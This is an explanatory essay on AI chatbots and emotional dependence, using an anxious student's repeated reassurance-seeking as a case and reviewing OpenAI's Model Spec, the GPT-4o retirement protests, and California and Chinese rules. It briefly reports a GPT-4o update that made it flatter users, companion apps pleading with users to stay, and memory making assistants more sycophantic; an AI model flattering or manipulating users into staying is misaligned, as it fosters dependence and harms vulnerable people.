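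OpenAI's sample reply is to a different user, who says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The reply includes thanks, a statement that the model is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and then a question about what makes these conversations feel easier. The question could help the user work out what they are avoiding, but it also gives them a reason to keep talking to the model.

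A year later, OpenAI's rules were stricter. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. With users under 18, it should also refuse romantic role-play and not present itself as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its predecessor in difficult conversations with teenagers about emotional reliance.

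The card also describes tests in which the danger becomes clear only from the whole conversation, but these cover self-harm and violence. In an account of related work on the same two dangers, OpenAI says that recognising risk that emerges over time is a difficult, long-term challenge. A growing habit of asking for reassurance is a risk of this kind.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version made explicit that models should respect and support users' relationships with other people. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and a user's instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of what they value.

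This leaves the student's case open. Her fifth question is a clear instruction, but she may value recovering from OCD more than getting another answer, and a model could be faithful to the instruction or to that preference.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, offers a more useful test, which is whether the person would, on reflection, endorse relying on the model. A housebound person who enjoys an evening chat probably would, but the student, who has told her therapist that she wants to stop asking, would not. The test is hard to apply in her case because she turns to the model at midnight, when she isn't reflecting.

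Anthropic has also studied how people use Claude for emotional support. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) summarises that research, reporting that people grew more positive over the course of a conversation and that Claude rarely challenged them except for safety reasons such as self-harm. The increase in positivity alone doesn't show that the conversations helped.

### Losing GPT-4o

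OpenAI eventually withdrew GPT-4o altogether, as *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, including a few days in April 2025 when an update made it flatter users. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. During the launch, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option.

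Users who chose the restored GPT-4o sometimes got answers from another model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) had announced a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. By late September, ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation, regardless of which one the user had chosen. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February.

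*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from nine days of the August protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning. Others objected mainly to having no say, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

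Wu followed the protest until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts. Of those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Only 2% of the posts with enough text to classify were mainly about finding an alternative. Posting peaked around the final retirement, so two weeks' notice evidently didn't resolve users' objections.

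These posts are good evidence that some people were distressed. They came from 6,270 accounts in Wu's study and 381 in Lai's, so they can't show how ChatGPT's other users felt. Neither study measured how long the distress lasted, whether anyone became ill, or whether some people were better off six months later. Lai also describes earlier research which found that when the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users grieved as if for a death, while others tried to recreate their companion on another service.

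*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of what the newer models could do. But the users were probably right that something had changed. OpenAI reported that clinicians found far fewer undesired replies from the October version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in conversations about attachment. A reply clinicians counted as an improvement may have seemed cold to someone used to GPT-4o.

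Parents in SPACE withdraw support differently from how OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. The father announces one change in advance and stays in the house while his daughter is upset. In August, users lost GPT-4o all at once, without time to prepare, and an unfamiliar model replaced it. Bringing GPT-4o back may have been kind, but it also showed users that protest works, just as the father shows his daughter when he gives in at half past ten. The February retirement came with notice, but it still happened in one step and on the same day for everyone, whether they used GPT-4o for spreadsheets or talked to it every night.

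A closer equivalent to SPACE would have kept the familiar assistant and changed one behaviour at a time, telling users what would change and when. It is unknown whether this would have hurt users less. The comparison fits only some users, since many had lost a useful tool and had no habit to overcome.

### Rules on dependence

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. They must also make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

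An earlier version of the bill would also have restricted rewards given at unpredictable intervals, a form of intermittent reinforcement, but legislators removed that provision. The remaining provisions address long sessions more than what brings people back. For example, a 16-year-old who asks about the front door for ten minutes every night would never see the three-hour reminder.

China's internet regulator addressed dependence more directly in draft measures on human-like AI services, published for comment in December 2025. Under the draft, companies would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, look for signs of dependence and step in when they found them. They couldn't obstruct users who wanted to leave, which would probably stop some companion apps from pleading with users to stay. They would also have to warn users before withdrawing a service. Checking for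 dependence would reduce users' privacy, because companies can't detect it without monitoring how people feel and what they confide.

### Objections to holding back

Refusing reassurance could abandon someone at the worst moment. The student may have nobody else to ask at midnight, and this time there may really be someone at the door. The research on families supports only staying with the person while no longer repeating the same answer. It doesn't justify withholding comfort in an emergency.

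A chatbot also can't diagnose OCD from a few questions, and it shouldn't tell her she has it. But it can detect that she has asked the same question four times in an hour without adding anything new. Her father needed little more than that, though he also knew her history.

Repetition can have other causes. A parent who keeps asking about a baby's medicine may have misunderstood the dose, and refusing to answer could be dangerous. An assistant should answer again if the facts have changed, if the person seems not to have understood, or if a mistake would be serious. An assistant without memory will also miss repetition across separate conversations, but memory can make it more sycophantic.

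The hardest objection to answer is that adults have the right to choose their own company. Volpato and colleagues studied 24 adults who used AI for emotional support at least once a week. All of them valued its convenience, and most had fewer social and privacy worries with it than with people. The study excluded anyone taking medication for their mental health, so it provides little evidence about the people most at risk.

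Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions that included vulnerable users. Those dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often wanted affirming replies. But one anxious user complained that ChatGPT gave out statistics about illnesses without question, which kept the anxiety going. One fixed level of agreement won't suit both kinds of user.

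OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that if the company trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be deciding what is moral for everyone. This is a strong argument against deciding for a lonely adult that they have talked to a companion for long enough. It is much weaker in the student's case, because she has already said that she wants to stop asking. An assistant that declined her fifth question would be following a choice she made in a calmer moment. It could make that choice clearer by asking her in the afternoon how she would like it to respond at midnight.

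### Declining the fifth answer

Suppose she has agreed to this and now asks about the door for the fifth time. The assistant might reply:

> I can see you're still frightened, and I'm sorry it's such a hard night. You've asked me about the door four times, and we agreed I wouldn't keep answering, so I won't answer this time. I know that's uncomfortable. I think you can feel unsure and still go to bed. If something new has happened, or you're in danger or thinking of hurting yourself, I want to know now, and we'll deal with that first.

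The reply follows the pattern of the supportive statements in SPACE. It doesn't mention whether the door is locked or how unlikely a burglary is, since either would answer her a fifth time. It also doesn't end with a question that invites her to keep discussing the door. The last sentence lets her report a real emergency, though she might also use it to start the questions again.

Even this reply could reassure her, because she may think the assistant would have warned her if the door were open. A therapist would notice this within a week or two and change the plan. To do the same, an assistant would have to recognise that its refusal had become part of the ritual.

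The audits can show whether a chatbot gives replies like this one, but not whether such replies help. Finding that out would take a randomised trial of an assistant that declines repeated questions, similar to the trial Zaboski and colleagues propose for limits on AI use.
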